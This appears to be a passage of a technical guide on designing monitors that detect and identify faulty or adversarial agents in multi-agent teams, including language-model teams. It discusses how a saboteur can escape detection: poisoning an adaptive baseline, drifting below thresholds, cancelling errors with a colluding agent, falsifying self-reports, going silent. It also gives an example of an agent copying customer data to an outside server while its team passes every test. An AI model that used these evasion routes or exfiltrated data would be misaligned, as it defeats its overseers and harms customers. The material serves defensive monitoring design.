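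The tests of AcMAS covered five benchmark settings and three families of attack, including attacks that spread malicious instructions through innocent-looking messages. When the agents worked in fixed rounds, AcMAS had an F1 of 0.94, compared with 0.72 for detectors based on communication patterns. When each agent worked at its own pace, AcMAS scored 0.93 and the communication-based detectors scored 0.38. Those detectors rely on agents working in fixed rounds, while AcMAS evaluates each response separately. Its F1 stayed between 0.92 and 0.97 with different models and with teams of 8 to 80 agents.

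AcMAS also tries to repair a flagged agent by shifting its activations towards the normal pattern. With this correction, teams completed 97% of their tasks, compared with 83% for methods that isolated the suspected agent.

For teams that work in rounds, AcMAS can update its normal pattern using agents it has just cleared. Each update keeps 70% of the old pattern, so after five rounds the original accounts for only 17% of the current one. A saboteur that escapes detection would therefore help define what counts as normal. The method also needs a separate normal pattern for each type of model. An operator who uses a model through a company's online service usually can't read its activations.

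Activations may reveal honest errors less well than they reveal attacks. In *ReCast*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a language model's activations could distinguish the step that caused a failure from the other steps in a log. They found little separation and had to train another network to bring out the difference. Their activations came from a model reading the log, while AcMAS uses those of the agents themselves, so the results don't conflict. But an agent under attack is working from malicious instructions, whereas one that misreads a date is following its normal instructions and may show no unusual activations.

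## When team-level detection fails

Many failures to find a bad agent come from noise or short records, and more data fixes them. Others remain however much data is collected, because misbehaviour by either of two agents would produce the same team-level signals. A designer can look for such cases before building the detector by working out how each agent's misbehaviour would change the signals.

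### Two agents and one pass rate

Suppose agent A finds sources for a question and agent B writes the answer. The team passes 90% of its tasks if both work properly and 60% if either one slacks. Over 20 tasks, an alarm that goes off at 15 or fewer passes detects slacking 95% of the time, with a 4% chance of a false alarm.

The monitor can't tell from the pass rate which agent is slacking, because any record, such as 12 passes and 8 failures, is as probable if A slacks as if B does. If the monitor initially considers the two equally suspect, or has some earlier reason to think A is the culprit with 70% probability, its view will be the same after a million tasks.

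A second signal that only A affects solves the problem. Suppose the monitor also checks whether A's links open. They open in 95% of tasks if A works properly and in 75% if A slacks, whatever B does. After an alarm, the monitor names A if the links opened in 17 or fewer of the 20 tasks, and B otherwise. It is right 91% of the time if A is slacking and 92% if B is. More data now helps, since both figures exceed 99% with 100 tasks and a suitable cut-off.

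A more detailed team result can do the same without access to A's work. Suppose the monitor records whether each answer is right, late or wrong.

| Who slacks | Right | Late | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 90% | 5% | 5% |
| A | 60% | 35% | 5% |
| B | 60% | 5% | 35% |

The last two rows have the same share of right answers, but a slow search makes answers late and careless writing makes them wrong.

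Other extra signals don't help identify which agent is slacking. If slacking by either agent makes a run 10% longer, a longer run is a sign that someone is slacking but not of who it is. Unequal effects on the pass rate aren't enough either. Suppose slacking by A lowers the rate from 90% to 60% and slacking by B lowers it to 75%. A rate of 60% then points to A, but a rate of 75% could mean that B always slacks or that A slacks in half the tasks.

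The monitor can also create a new signal by changing the team. For example, it can replace A with a trusted substitute. The pass rate will then return to 90% only if A was the underperforming agent.

### The condition for naming an agent

Economists studied the same problem as a question of pay. The classic treatment is Bengt Holmström's *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982). Border (2004) describes the task in *Moral hazard in teams*, a set of notes on the model, as finding a pay scheme for workers who can observe only the team's total output, not one another's effort.

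Suppose five workers share their output equally, and one of them saves effort worth 3 units by slacking. If this lowers the output by 6, the slacker's own share drops by only 1.2, so the worker gains by slacking. A scheme that gives each worker 8 units if the output reaches 40, and nothing otherwise, removes this incentive without identifying who slacked, but four honest workers lose their pay whenever one slacks. Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams*, showed that such schemes do not generally work when workers dislike risk, and studied a "massacre" contract that punishes everyone but one when output is low. In a team of machines, collective penalties can't replace identifying the faulty agent, because faults such as a broken camera do not respond to incentives.

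The general condition for identifying which agent deviated comes from the theory of repeated games, in which players cooperate because the others can punish a deviation later. *The Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Information* (Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin, 1994) studies players who see only a public outcome that depends partly on chance. Its central condition requires some pattern of play in which no deviation by one player gives the same probabilities of the public outcomes as a deviation by another. In the two-agent example, the pass rate alone violates this condition, but the pass rate and the link check together satisfy it.

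*Folk theorems by FLM (1994)* (2005), an economist's summary of the theorem, distinguishes two requirements. Detection requires "individual full rank", which means that different actions by one player have distinguishable effects. Identification requires "pairwise full rank", which means that deviations by different players also have distinguishable effects. The pass rate meets the first requirement but not the second.

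The condition requires only that the probabilities differ, by any amount. The theorem concerns players who value the future almost as much as the present, so they can wait for evidence. If A's links opened in 94% of tasks when A slacked, instead of 75%, the condition would still hold, but the monitor would need about 3,100 tasks to detect the slacking with 80% probability and a 5% false-alarm rate.

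In his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (2016), Holmström gives a related test for whether an extra signal is worth having. If x is the existing signal, y the new one and e the agent's effort, y is worthless when the joint probability splits into

f(x, y | e) = g(x | e) × h(y | x)

The second factor does not contain e, so a monitor that knows x learns nothing more from y about what the agent did. His example is burglary insurance. Locking the doors makes a break-in less likely but does not affect how much a burglar takes, so an insurer can learn about the owner's precautions from the break-in but not from the size of the loss. To use the test for identification, a designer replaces e with the name of the agent at fault and asks whether y still depends on it once x is known.

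Holmström points out that a signal can be informative either by reflecting the agent's effort directly, as the link check does, or by revealing the luck that affected the agent's result. A record of web outages would do the second, by showing when broken links were not A's fault. Without such a record, a monitor that sees an agent's output but not its effort will make mistakes. Rauh (2017) notes that an employer in this position catches every worker who shirks but also punishes those who had bad luck.

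*Joint Production in Teams* examines how many different outputs an employer has to measure. If n workers make K separate choices in total and the team has m measured outputs, a pay scheme that motivates them efficiently generally exists only if K/(n − 1) is less than m. For five workers with one choice each, the ratio is 1.25, so the employer needs two outputs. This result concerns pay and does not guarantee that the employer can identify a slacker. As in the two-agent example, though, the number of distinct measurements can matter more than the number of repetitions.

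### When the observer sees every move

A monitor can do much better if it sees what each agent did. *Identifying the Deviator* (Alon, Gunby and colleagues, 2022) considers players who each follow a known rule, which may involve chance. If they all follow their rules, their sequence of moves almost always reaches a certain target. If it misses, an observer applies a blame function, which assigns one player to each such sequence.

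Alon and colleagues proved that a good blame function always exists if only one player deviates. Let ε be an upper limit on the probability that n players who follow the rules miss the target. Then, however the deviator plays, the probability that the target is missed and an innocent player takes the blame is at most

2 × √((n − 1) × ε)

If players who follow the rules are certain to reach the target, this probability is zero. The table shows the limit for two team sizes.

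| Chance that a sound team misses the target | Limit with two agents | Limit with five agents |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 63% | No useful limit |
| 1% | 20% | 40% |
| 0.1% | 6.3% | 13% |
| 0.01% | 2% | 4% |

The guarantee is useless for a target that sound teams often miss. For example, if the target is to pass a single task, a team with a 90% pass rate misses it 10% of the time. The observer can instead choose a target that covers many tasks, such as passing at least 150 out of 200. A team with a 90% pass rate almost always meets that target, while a team with a 60% pass rate almost never does. The limit for a small team then falls below 0.1%.

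The paper's main example uses coin flips. Alice and Bob take turns flipping a fair coin and reporting the result, and each sees the other's reports. Heads moves a marker one step to the right and tails one step to the left. The marker starts at position 10, and with fair coins it is certain to reach zero eventually. Suppose it never does. If one player reported heads too often, counting each player's heads is enough to identify the culprit. But the culprit may have kept the counts balanced by reporting heads when the marker was close to zero and tails when it was further away.

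Alon and colleagues' blame function therefore first tests for an excess of heads, then tracks the square of the marker's position. A fair flip raises this square by 1 on average. From position 6, for example, the marker moves to 5 or 7, and the squares 25 and 49 average 37 instead of 36. A player who keeps the marker near zero without letting it reach zero has to cancel the increases from the other player's fair flips. The square therefore falls, on balance, over the culprit's own turns, which identifies the culprit with probability 1 in an infinite sequence.

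The calculation requires knowing who made each move. An observer who knew only that the marker never reached zero could not tell whether Alice or Bob was at fault. The pass-rate example has the same limitation. A blame function that receives only the word "fail" must always name the same agent. If it names A, it blames A for all of B's failures, which occur in 40% of tasks when B slacks.

A short record of the moves can still be ambiguous. Suppose agents A and B should each skip a slow check in a random 10% of runs, and a run fails only if both skip it. If both comply, 1% of runs fail. If one starts to skip the check every time, 10% fail, and every failed run contains the same two skipped checks whichever agent deviated. A rule that blames A after such a run will be wrong whenever B deviated. Alon and colleagues use a case like this to show that only the constant in their limit could be improved.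 With records of many runs, a monitor can tell the agents apart, because one skips the check every time and the other in about 10% of runs. The monitor therefore needs records of successful runs as well as failed ones.

The designer must also construct the blame function, because the theorem's proof only shows that a good one exists. Even the coin-flip case needed a complicated rule. If the designer can specify how each agent might deviate, it is easier to use a rule from the proof that computes each agent's likelihood ratio for that deviation and blames the agent with the highest ratio.

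Detection is simplest when the agreed behaviour contains no randomness and everyone sees every move. In the games that Flesch and Solan (2022) study in *Repeated Games with Tail-Measurable Payoffs*, players need no statistics to respond to the first player who deviates from the agreed path.

### When agents see only part of what happens

Sometimes the agents have to identify the deviator themselves, with only a partial view of one another's actions. *Deviator Detection under Imperfect Monitoring* (Berwanger and Ramanujam, 2017) examines when the remaining agents can make the deviator's identity common knowledge, so that each agent knows who deviated, knows that the others know, and so on. The agents need this common knowledge to act against the deviator at the same moment.

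Berwanger and Ramanujam proved that the problem is undecidable if the system's shared state can stay hidden, which means that no algorithm can determine for every such team whether suitable strategies exist. Their proof uses a game in which the two sound players at first cannot tell a deviation by player X from one by player Y. The sound players can learn who deviated only by coordinating their moves until the game reaches a certain state, and it was already known that no general algorithm can decide whether such coordination is possible. A designer may still find a solution for a particular team.

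The problem becomes solvable if every agent always knows the shared state and only the actions are hidden. Berwanger and Ramanujam give the example of a network where each node either beeps or stays silent, and a silent node can hear whether at least one neighbour beeped. Identifying a deviator there requires at least two witnesses and two separate routes from them to every other node. With only one witness, the other nodes couldn't tell a true accusation from a false one made by a witness who was itself the deviator. The connectivity conditions for consensus networks rest on similar reasoning.

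In a network whose nodes signal by beeping, listeners also can't tell apart two nodes with exactly the same neighbours. An unexpected beep from either one reaches the same listeners and sounds the same. The designer can fix this by adding a link to one of the two or by giving each node its own tone.

If a team of agents shares a task, it helps to keep a record of the task's state that every agent and the monitor can read. With that record, there are fewer possible explanations to consider when something goes wrong.

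### Agents that report their own contributions

The link check in the two-agent example works because A can't alter the result. If A instead reported how many of its links opened, A could slack and still report 95%. The monitor would then receive the same signals as when B slacks, and it would blame B. A self-report therefore doesn't meet the condition for identifying an adversarial agent.

Holmström encountered the problem in his first job, collecting factory data for a central model that Ahlstrom, a Finnish conglomerate, wanted to use to plan its investments. The data arrived slowly, and factory staff wanted to know which numbers would secure enough money for their own plans. He came to doubt the data for both technical and strategic reasons and recommended that the company give up the project.

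As the spacecraft example showed, an independent measurement of the total can reveal that at least one report is false. The monitor can also look for an agent whose reports stay on plan while the work that depends on that agent gets worse.

The monitor should compute contributions from data that the suspect does not control, such as raw images or a neighbour's measurements. If it can't do this for every report, it can check a random sample. Suppose it recomputes 10% of the reports and the agents cannot predict which. An agent that falsifies every report then has a 12% chance of avoiding a check over 20 reports and a 0.5% chance over 50. An agent that falsifies only a few reports is more likely to avoid a check on those reports, so the monitor should check a larger share of the reports that matter most.

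### Deviations below the threshold

Every threshold allows some harm. In the spacecraft example, losses just under the 0.10 threshold could add up to almost a full period's work over ten periods. A designer should therefore calculate the largest loss that can build up without an alarm, as well as the smallest fault that triggers one.

*Security of Distributed Gradient Descent Against Byzantine Agents* (Anand and Bastianello, 2025) studies agents that jointly minimise a total cost by exchanging estimates and taking small steps that lower their own costs. One agent monitors how much its estimate changes from step to step, which should approach zero as the team settles. It raises an alarm if the average squared change over a window exceeds a threshold. The paper then calculates upper and lower bounds on the highest team cost that a bad agent can cause without triggering the alarm, if the size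 of its interference has a fixed limit.

One proposed method is to calculate an upper bound on the worst case for every acceptable threshold and choose the threshold with the lowest bound. A looser threshold allows every deviation that a tighter one does and some others, so the true worst case can never improve as the threshold loosens. The method therefore favours the tightest threshold in the range. The calculation does not include false alarms, so the designer has to use the false-alarm rate to set the tightest acceptable threshold.

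Anand and Bastianello also conclude that a bad agent can do unlimited damage if its interference is unlimited and it is not the monitoring agent. In that case, a threshold on the residual is not enough. The designer also has to restrict what any agent can contribute, for example by rejecting messages outside a physically possible range.

A small but lasting loss often pushes the residuals to one side, even if no single residual is large. If a sound agent's noise is independent and symmetric around the prediction, the chance that 20 successive readings all fall below it is about one in a million. A cumulative test such as CUSUM adds up this kind of evidence over time.

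Measuring smaller groups also helps. *Diseconomies of Scale in Employment Contracts* (Rasmusen and Zenger, 1990) found that small teams can have more efficient contracts than large ones when an employer sees only joint output. With 20 agents and independent noise, the monitor needed 180 observations of the total to detect a shift of one standard deviation in one agent. If it measures four groups of five separately, it needs only 45 observations of each group's total, and an alarm narrows the search to five agents. This requires a task with a separate measurable result for each group.

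### A wrong prediction

A sound team appears faulty when the expected value is wrong. The usual sign is that all the residuals move together. In the glare example, each spacecraft delivered 6.8 of the planned 8 units, or 85%. A monitor that tested each spacecraft against the plan with a threshold of 0.10 would flag all five.

Holmström recommends comparing agents with one another when outside conditions affect them all, because the others' results provide information about those conditions. A monitor can do this by dividing each agent's ratio of actual to expected progress by the team's median ratio. Suppose glare reduces four spacecraft to 85% of their expected progress, while the fifth, which also has a slipped camera, reaches only 55%. Dividing by the median of 0.85 gives the four sound spacecraft a ratio of 1 and the faulty one a ratio of about 0.65.

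The comparison works only if the conditions affect every agent by about the same proportion. If the sun shines directly into one spacecraft's camera, that spacecraft will stand out even if it is sound. The median also depends on most agents being sound. If three of the five spacecraft have slipped cameras, the median is 0.55 and the two sound spacecraft appear to be 55% better than planned.

Comparing agents with each other cannot reveal a fault they all share, so the monitor should also keep the residual of the team total. If the total is low but no agent differs from the others, the designer should check the prediction, the environment and anything the agents have in common before suspecting a single agent.

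Holmström warns that comparing people who work together can harm cooperation or lead them to collude. The warning applies to artificial agents if the operator uses the comparison to reward, train or select them. An agent can then improve its relative score by making its teammates do worse.

### A baseline that follows a slow drift

Some monitors update their expected value from recent readings so that they can follow legitimate changes in the task. These monitors miss a fault that develops slowly enough, because the expected value shifts along with the faulty readings.

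Suppose a monitor moves its expected value 10% of the way towards each new reading, and a spacecraft's contribution falls by 0.02 units per reading as its lens clouds. The gap between the expected and actual values grows at first but levels off at 0.02/0.1 = 0.2 units. If the alarm threshold is 0.5 units, the monitor never raises an alarm, even after 300 readings, when the contribution has fallen from 8 units to 2. In general, this monitor misses any steady drift smaller than the update rate times the threshold, which here is 0.05 units per reading.

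A slower update rate lowers that limit but also makes the monitor slower to accept legitimate changes. Recomputing the threshold from recent readings can make drift harder to detect, because drift increases the spread of those readings and so raises the threshold.

The solution is to keep a fixed reference from when the team was known to be sound and limit how far the expected value may move from it. With a limit of 1 unit, the clouding lens would trigger an alarm after about 60 readings, when the spacecraft has lost about 1.2 units. Some alarms will come from real changes in the task, so an operator should decide whether to accept a new reference. Agents can also occasionally repeat a standard test whose result shouldn't change with the task, such as photographing a surface of known brightness.

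Operators can notice the problem without waiting for an alarm if they plot the monitor's expected value over time. If that value moves steadily in one direction while the residuals stay small and the team objective slowly worsens, the monitor is probably learning to treat a fault as normal.

### Several bad agents

Levine and colleagues' condition compares deviations by one player at a time. Alon and colleagues' theorem also covers only a single deviator, and they don't know whether it extends to joint deviations. A designer who expects two bad agents therefore has to compare the effects of sets of agents. A's effect must differ from B's, and the joint effect of A and B must also differ from that of A and C and from anything that D could cause alone.

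Two faults can cancel each other by accident or by agreement. Suppose a team averages its members' estimates of a position, and one sensor reads 2 metres too high while another reads 2 metres too low. The average is correct, so the team-level residual is zero, but the average will be wrong as soon as either sensor drops out. If the monitor has access to individual contributions, the faults will show up as two residuals of similar size and opposite sign that tend to occur together.

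A monitor that sees only team-level results needs a second result that weights the agents differently. Suppose one sensor reads 2 too high and another reads 2 too low. In a result that weights them equally, their errors contribute 2 − 2 = 0. If a second result gives double weight to the second sensor, the errors contribute 2 − 4 = −2, which the monitor can detect. More generally, if the effects are linear, a group of bad agents can always find errors that cancel in every signal when the group has more members than there are independent signals. The designer should therefore have at least as many independent signals as bad agents to guard against, and more are needed to identify which agents are bad.

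Anand and Bastianello state, without formal proof, that for their detector the lower bound on the damage from two bad agents is at least the sum of the bounds for each alone. A threshold that keeps the loss from one bad agent acceptable may therefore be too loose for two.

Regrouping agents also makes cancellation harder, because two agents can cancel each other's effects on a group's result only while both belong to that group. An alarm that appears whenever the monitor separates a certain pair is strong evidence about that pair. Where agents vouch for one another, the designer should choose witnesses with different makers, operators or software, since one intruder or bug may compromise several similar agents.

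### Harm outside the team objective

A team-level signal contains no information about harm that the objective doesn't measure. Suppose a team of language models writes a program that passes every test, while one of them copies customer data to an outside server. The pass rate is the same as a sound team's, so it can't be used even to detect the deviation.

Holmström mentions the scandal at the bank Wells Fargo, where powerful but misaligned incentives led some managers to sell phony accounts to increase their bonuses. These managers looked successful by the measure that determined their bonuses, which did not include the harm to customers and to the bank's reputation. *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) models work with several tasks and can explain why employers may pay fixed wages even when they have good measures of output.

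The residual gives no warning here, although a better-than-planned result can be a reason to investigate, as with the spacecraft that left its assigned orbit. Other evidence has to come from outside the objective, such as complaints, unexplained costs, or unusual use of fuel or network connections.

The designer should therefore list the harms that the objective leaves out and give each important one its own signal and threshold. For the programming team, one signal could be a record of every outside connection, kept by the network rather than by the agents. If these harms are instead added to the objective as penalties, good results can offset them. For example, if a prohibited connection subtracts 5 points and a faster program adds 6, the total improves. A separate alarm for the connection does not depend on how well the team performs.

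## Testing a detector and acting on an alarm

Calculations can show whether a fault is identifiable and roughly how long it will take to find, but they depend on assumptions about noise that may not hold for the real team. The designer therefore has to set the thresholds, then run the detector on the team or a good simulation of it and count its mistakes. An operator needs those counts to decide how to respond to an alarm, because a monitor watching many normal agents will sometimes flag one.

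### Recording sound runs and injecting faults

The designer first records runs in which every agent is neither faulty nor adversarial. These runs should include the changes that occur in normal service, such as changes in lighting or workload and planned switches between tasks. *Benchmarking Diagnostic Algorithms on an Electrical Power System Testbed* (Kurtoglu, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2009) tested ten diagnostic programs on a NASA power system like those in spacecraft. The same test procedure works for a team of agents, although the power system is a single system.

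A program called RODON had a false-alarm rate of 6% on a small version of the system, where nobody switched any equipment during a run, and 54% on the full version, which included planned switching. Some false alarms on the full version occurred because a relay's sensor could still show the old position 51 milliseconds after a command, and some programs treated this as a fault. The full version also had more parts and allowed several faults at once, so switching may not explain the whole difference.

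The next step is to inject faults because, as *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) explains, many are too rare, too dependent on timing or too dangerous to wait for. The designer chooses the type, size and start time of each fault and injects it into each agent in turn. With five agents, four types, three sizes and five start times, this takes 300 runs, or 60 per agent. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) recommends injecting faults where one agent delegates work to another, and replaying failures from earlier trials.

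The designer also has to confirm that each injected fault took effect. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Agentic Executions Fail*, did this for five applications, each with three to five language-model agents. They injected ten types of fault, including slow tools, altered tool results and tasks sent to the wrong agent. For each of the 250 faulty runs, they used a fault-free run with the same model and input, and automatically compared the two to check for the expected difference. They also removed all traces of the injection from the logs, so that a detector could not use them to identify the fault.

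One fault was hard to confirm even with a matching run. Zhang and colleagues delayed an agent's reply by about 15 seconds, but the measured difference ranged from −3 to +26 seconds because the agent's working time varied. A detector that misses such a fault may have had little evidence of it. Across the ten fault types, the best language model they tested identified the right type from a single log in 24.8% of cases, compared with 10% for guessing.

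### What to measure

The test should report false alarms per agent-day (one agent monitored for one day), the share of faults missed, the delay, and the share of alarms that name the right agent. An alarm that comes before the injected fault counts as a false alarm, which is how Kurtoglu and colleagues scored it. If it counted as a detection, a detector that always raises an alarm would look perfect. One of their programs missed no faults on the small system but had a false-alarm rate of 82%.

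The measures need to appear together because a designer can improve one at the expense of another. Two versions of a program called HyDE show how large this trade-off can be on the small system. HyDE-A waited for readings to settle before making a diagnosis, while HyDE-S did not wait as long. They also processed the sensor data differently.

| Version | False-alarm rate | Faults missed | Average time to detect a fault |
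|---|---|---|---|
| HyDE-A | 0% | 47% | 13.2 seconds |
| HyDE-S | 20% | 7% | 0.13 seconds |

The designer then repeats the test with faults that played no part in tuning. Kurtoglu and colleagues gave developers sample runs and scored their programs on new ones, but both sets came from the same published list of fault types. The results therefore show only how the programs handle new examples of known faults. To test a detector on unknown faults, a designer could tune it on slipped cameras and weak thrusters, then test it on a sensor that freezes at a normal-looking value. Only one of the nine programs on NASA's small system caught a fault like that. If the designer changes the detector after seeing the result, the next test needs another new type of fault.

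### How many runs support a claim

The spacecraft simulations had too few runs to support a claim of under 2% false alarms. Supporting that claim with 95% confidence takes about 150 independent runs without a false alarm, because if the true rate were 2% per run, the chance of seeing none would be 0.98^150, or about 4.8%. More generally, after n independent runs without a false alarm, the 95% upper limit on the rate is about 3/n.

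| Claim, with 95% confidence | Result needed |
|---|---|
| Under 2% false alarms | None in 149 runs, 1 in 236, or 2 in 313 |
| Under 0.1% false alarms | None in about 3,000 runs |
| At least 90% of faults caught | All of 29 injected faults |

The tests described above are too small to support a claim of a 2% false-alarm rate. Zhang and colleagues included 25 fault-free runs, so zero false alarms would show only that a detector's rate is below 11%. ProADAPT, the most accurate program on NASA's small system, raised one false alarm in 30 fault-free runs, so its true rate could be as high as 15%.

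The runs also have to be independent. Five spacecraft on the same orbit meet the same glare, so 30 such orbits are closer to 30 trials than to 150. The unit used for the false-alarm rate matters too. At 0.02 false alarms per agent-day, a team of 20 agents would average one every two and a half days.

### The chance that a flagged agent is bad

Suppose one agent in 1,000 is faulty on a given day. The detector catches 90% of faulty agents and wrongly flags 1% of sound ones. In 100,000 agent-days, the expected numbers are:

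| Condition of the agent | Agent-days | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty | 100 | 90 |
| Sound | 99,900 | 999 |
| Total | 100,000 | 1,089 |

Only 90 of the 1,089 flagged agents are faulty, so a flagged agent has about an 8% chance of being faulty. The detector is reasonably accurate, but there are so many sound agents that even 1% of them far outnumber the faulty ones.

A laboratory test can hide this problem. If half of the tested agents are faulty, 90 out of 91 alarms from the same detector are correct, or 99%. A designer should therefore recalculate this share with the fault rate expected in service.

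An alarm should first trigger a confirming check, preferably one with different weaknesses. If glare caused the alarm, a second photograph in the same light will probably give the same result. But if an independent check also catches 90% of faulty agents and wrongly fails 1% of sound ones, it would confirm 81 of the 90 faulty agents and about 10 of the 999 sound ones. This raises the chance that a confirmed agent is faulty to 89%, but the two steps together catch 81% of faulty agents instead of 90%.

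### Confirming an alarm with random checks

A check that is wrong fairly often can still be useful if the monitor can repeat it. *Distributed Team Orchestration via Supervisor Networks* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies several teams that compete in a repeated game and report their actions to supervisors, with some teams sending false reports. In each round, a supervisor may run a pass-or-fail check on whether a team's report matches what the team did. The same reasoning applies to agents within one team.

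Let a be the chance that a true report fails, b the chance that a false report passes, and p the share of rounds in which a dishonest team lies. The method works only if dishonest teams fail more often than honest ones:

a < (1 − p) × a + p × (1 − b)

Subtracting a from both sides gives p × (1 − a − b) > 0. The condition therefore holds if the team sometimes lies and the two error rates add up to less than 1. A coin toss doesn't meet it, because a and b are both 0.5.

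In Zhu and colleagues' simulation, a and b are both 5%, the supervisor checks half of all reports, and dishonest teams lie half the time. On average, an honest team fails a check in 2.5% of rounds and a dishonest team in 25%. The supervisor waits 50 rounds, then labels a team dishonest if it has failed in more than 10% of the rounds so far. After 50 rounds, an honest team has a 0.15% chance of being over that limit, and a dishonest team has a 99.3% chance.

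Zhu and colleagues also prove that the chance of a wrong label shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds. Their general guarantee is much weaker than these figures because it also covers every later round. With three honest and two dishonest teams, its upper bound on the chance of a mistake exceeds 100% after a 50-round wait, so it guarantees nothing. A wait of about 104 rounds brings the bound below 5%.

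These checks can also follow an alarm from another detector. Suppose a flagged agent has an 8% chance of being bad, and a bad agent falsifies half its reports. With the same error rates, a bad agent fails a check 50% of the time and a sound one 5% of the time, so each failure multiplies the odds that the agent is bad by 10. One failure raises the chance from 8% to 47%, and a second raises it to 90%. If the agent passes its first five checks, the chance falls from 8% to 0.4%.

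However, the check only compares an agent's report with its action. An intruder who points a spacecraft's camera at empty space and truthfully reports it will pass as often as a sound agent. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their supervisors can't tell a dishonest team from an honest one in rounds when the dishonest team reports truthfully. To catch harmful actions that an agent reports truthfully, the monitor still needs to compare the actions with the plan or measure their effect on the team objective.

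With the running average, a good record can also hide a later change, as it can with Wenger and colleagues' averaging rule. A team that reports truthfully for 1,000 rounds and then starts lying half the time would take about 500 more rounds to cross the 10% limit. The guarantee assumes that a dishonest team always lies at the same rate. A CUSUM on the failed checks would respond faster.

### Choosing a response

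If an alarm is false, a mild response wastes less of the agent's work than removing the agent does. Suppose five agents estimate a position independently and equally well, and the team averages their estimates. The table compares three responses to an alarm about one of them.

| Response | Increase in the variance of the average if the agent is sound | Share of the agent's error that reaches the average if it is bad |
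|---|---|---|
| Keep full weight | 0% | 20% |
| Halve its weight | 5% | 11% |
| Remove it | 25% | 0% |

Halving an agent's weight removes almost half of a bad agent's influence, with a fifth of the downside of removing the agent entirely. It is therefore a suitable response while an alarm is still unconfirmed, unless even one bad contribution could do serious harm.

Reassignment moves the suspect's work to another agent. If the suspect is sound, the team loses time in the handover and may use a less suitable agent. But the suspect can still do another task, so the team does not lose all of the suspect's work.

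Removing an agent makes sense only if the expected harm from keeping it exceeds its expected value. Suppose a sound agent adds 8 units of value per period and a bad one subtracts 20. Removal is then justified if the chance that the agent is bad is above 8/(8 + 20), or 29%. An alarm that is right 8% of the time doesn't meet that threshold, but one failed check raises the chance to 47%, which does. If a spacecraft with a slipped camera still adds 2 units, the operators should keep it even if they are certain about the fault, unless they have a replacement or it endangers the other spacecraft.

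In a team of language models, an operator can also respond by returning to a saved checkpoint and running the task again with a new plan or tighter limits, as Wang, Pei and colleagues (2026) describe in *Agent System Operations*. If the suspect was working properly, this wastes the work done since the checkpoint. A rollback cannot undo a sent email or a payment, so the operator should restrict a suspect's access to such tools before it can use them. Wang and colleagues note that responses are hard to test on a common benchmark because they depend so much on the particular system, which means designers have to test their own.

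### Reassigning work among robots

Cline and colleagues combined detection with reassignment in the progress monitor described earlier. Their monitor uses a Kalman filter, which combines a prediction with a noisy measurement and gives more weight to whichever is less uncertain. The filter tracks the completed fraction of a robot's task and the rate at which that fraction changes.

Suppose the filter estimates that a robot has completed 0.40 of its task and is gaining 0.02 per step. The filter therefore predicts 0.42, but the robot reports 0.39. If the prediction and the report each have a variance of 0.0001, the filter updates its estimate to 0.405, halfway between the two. The test statistic described earlier is then 0.0009/(0.0001 + 0.0001) = 4.5. This exceeds 3.84, the limit for a 5% false-alarm rate on a single reading.

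The monitor changes a robot's label from healthy to suspect only after a set number of consecutive alarms, and to faulty after a longer run. Cline and colleagues estimate that if each test has a false-alarm rate of 5%, requiring three alarms in a row cuts the rate to 0.05³, or about 0.01%. This assumes the tests are independent. In their simulations, each test uses a window of 15 readings, and successive windows share 14 of them, so one false alarm makes another more likely.

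Two more rules cover cases that the statistic handles badly. If a robot's estimated rate of progress stays near zero, the monitor raises an alarm even if the statistic is low. This rule caught stopped robots within about four steps, but it can also flag a planned pause. If reports stop arriving, the filter's uncertainty grows until the monitor suspends new fault labels. In that case, detection took tens of steps. A hostile robot could exploit this rule by staying silent, so a long silence should trigger a separate check.

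The label affects how the software assigns tasks. A suspect robot gets an added penalty, and a faulty one gets a very large penalty or becomes unavailable. The software also adds a penalty for each change of assignment, so that it doesn't keep moving robots around. Suppose robot A has a penalty of 1 and a spare has a penalty of 2. If suspicion adds 3 to A's penalty, the spare's penalty is now 2 lower than A's. Replacing A with the spare counts as two changes, so the software switches only if the penalty for each change is less than 1. The printed formulas don't require every task to have a robot, so a designer who uses them has to add that rule.

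Cline and colleagues ran two tests of reassignment on their simulated four-robot team, with readings every 0.1 seconds. In the first, robot 2's progress readings became noisier at step 25, and the monitor labelled the robot faulty at step 36. Robot 1 took over robot 2's task, the spare took over robot 1's task, and the team completed all three tasks. In the second, which was the run with the 8-step alarm, the spare finished the faulty robot's work.

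Both tests had a spare robot, so removing a robot left no task undone. Without a spare, a team would have to delay a task or leave it unfinished. In the first test, only robot 2's progress readings were faulty, so the software may have removed a robot that could still do its job. Cline and colleagues conclude that combining gradual demotion with exclusion protects the team's work better than immediate exclusion alone, but they give no figures for that comparison.

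Their results also suggest a fairly high false-alarm rate. They report the detector's accuracy at different fault sizes, with figures of 7% for runs with normal sensor noise and 8% for runs with no progress error. These are presumably the shares of fault-free runs that the detector flagged. Progress errors of up to 0.020 gave figures between 0% and 12%, so the detector flagged runs with small faults about as often as runs without a fault.

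An operator also needs a way to reinstate a sound agent after a false alarm. Zhu and colleagues' supervisors never remove a label, so one false alarm permanently excludes an honest team. Cline and colleagues' monitor restores a robot after enough normal readings, but a robot without a task makes no progress for the monitor to measure. The operator can give such a robot a low-risk task with a known result and return it to normal work if it passes.
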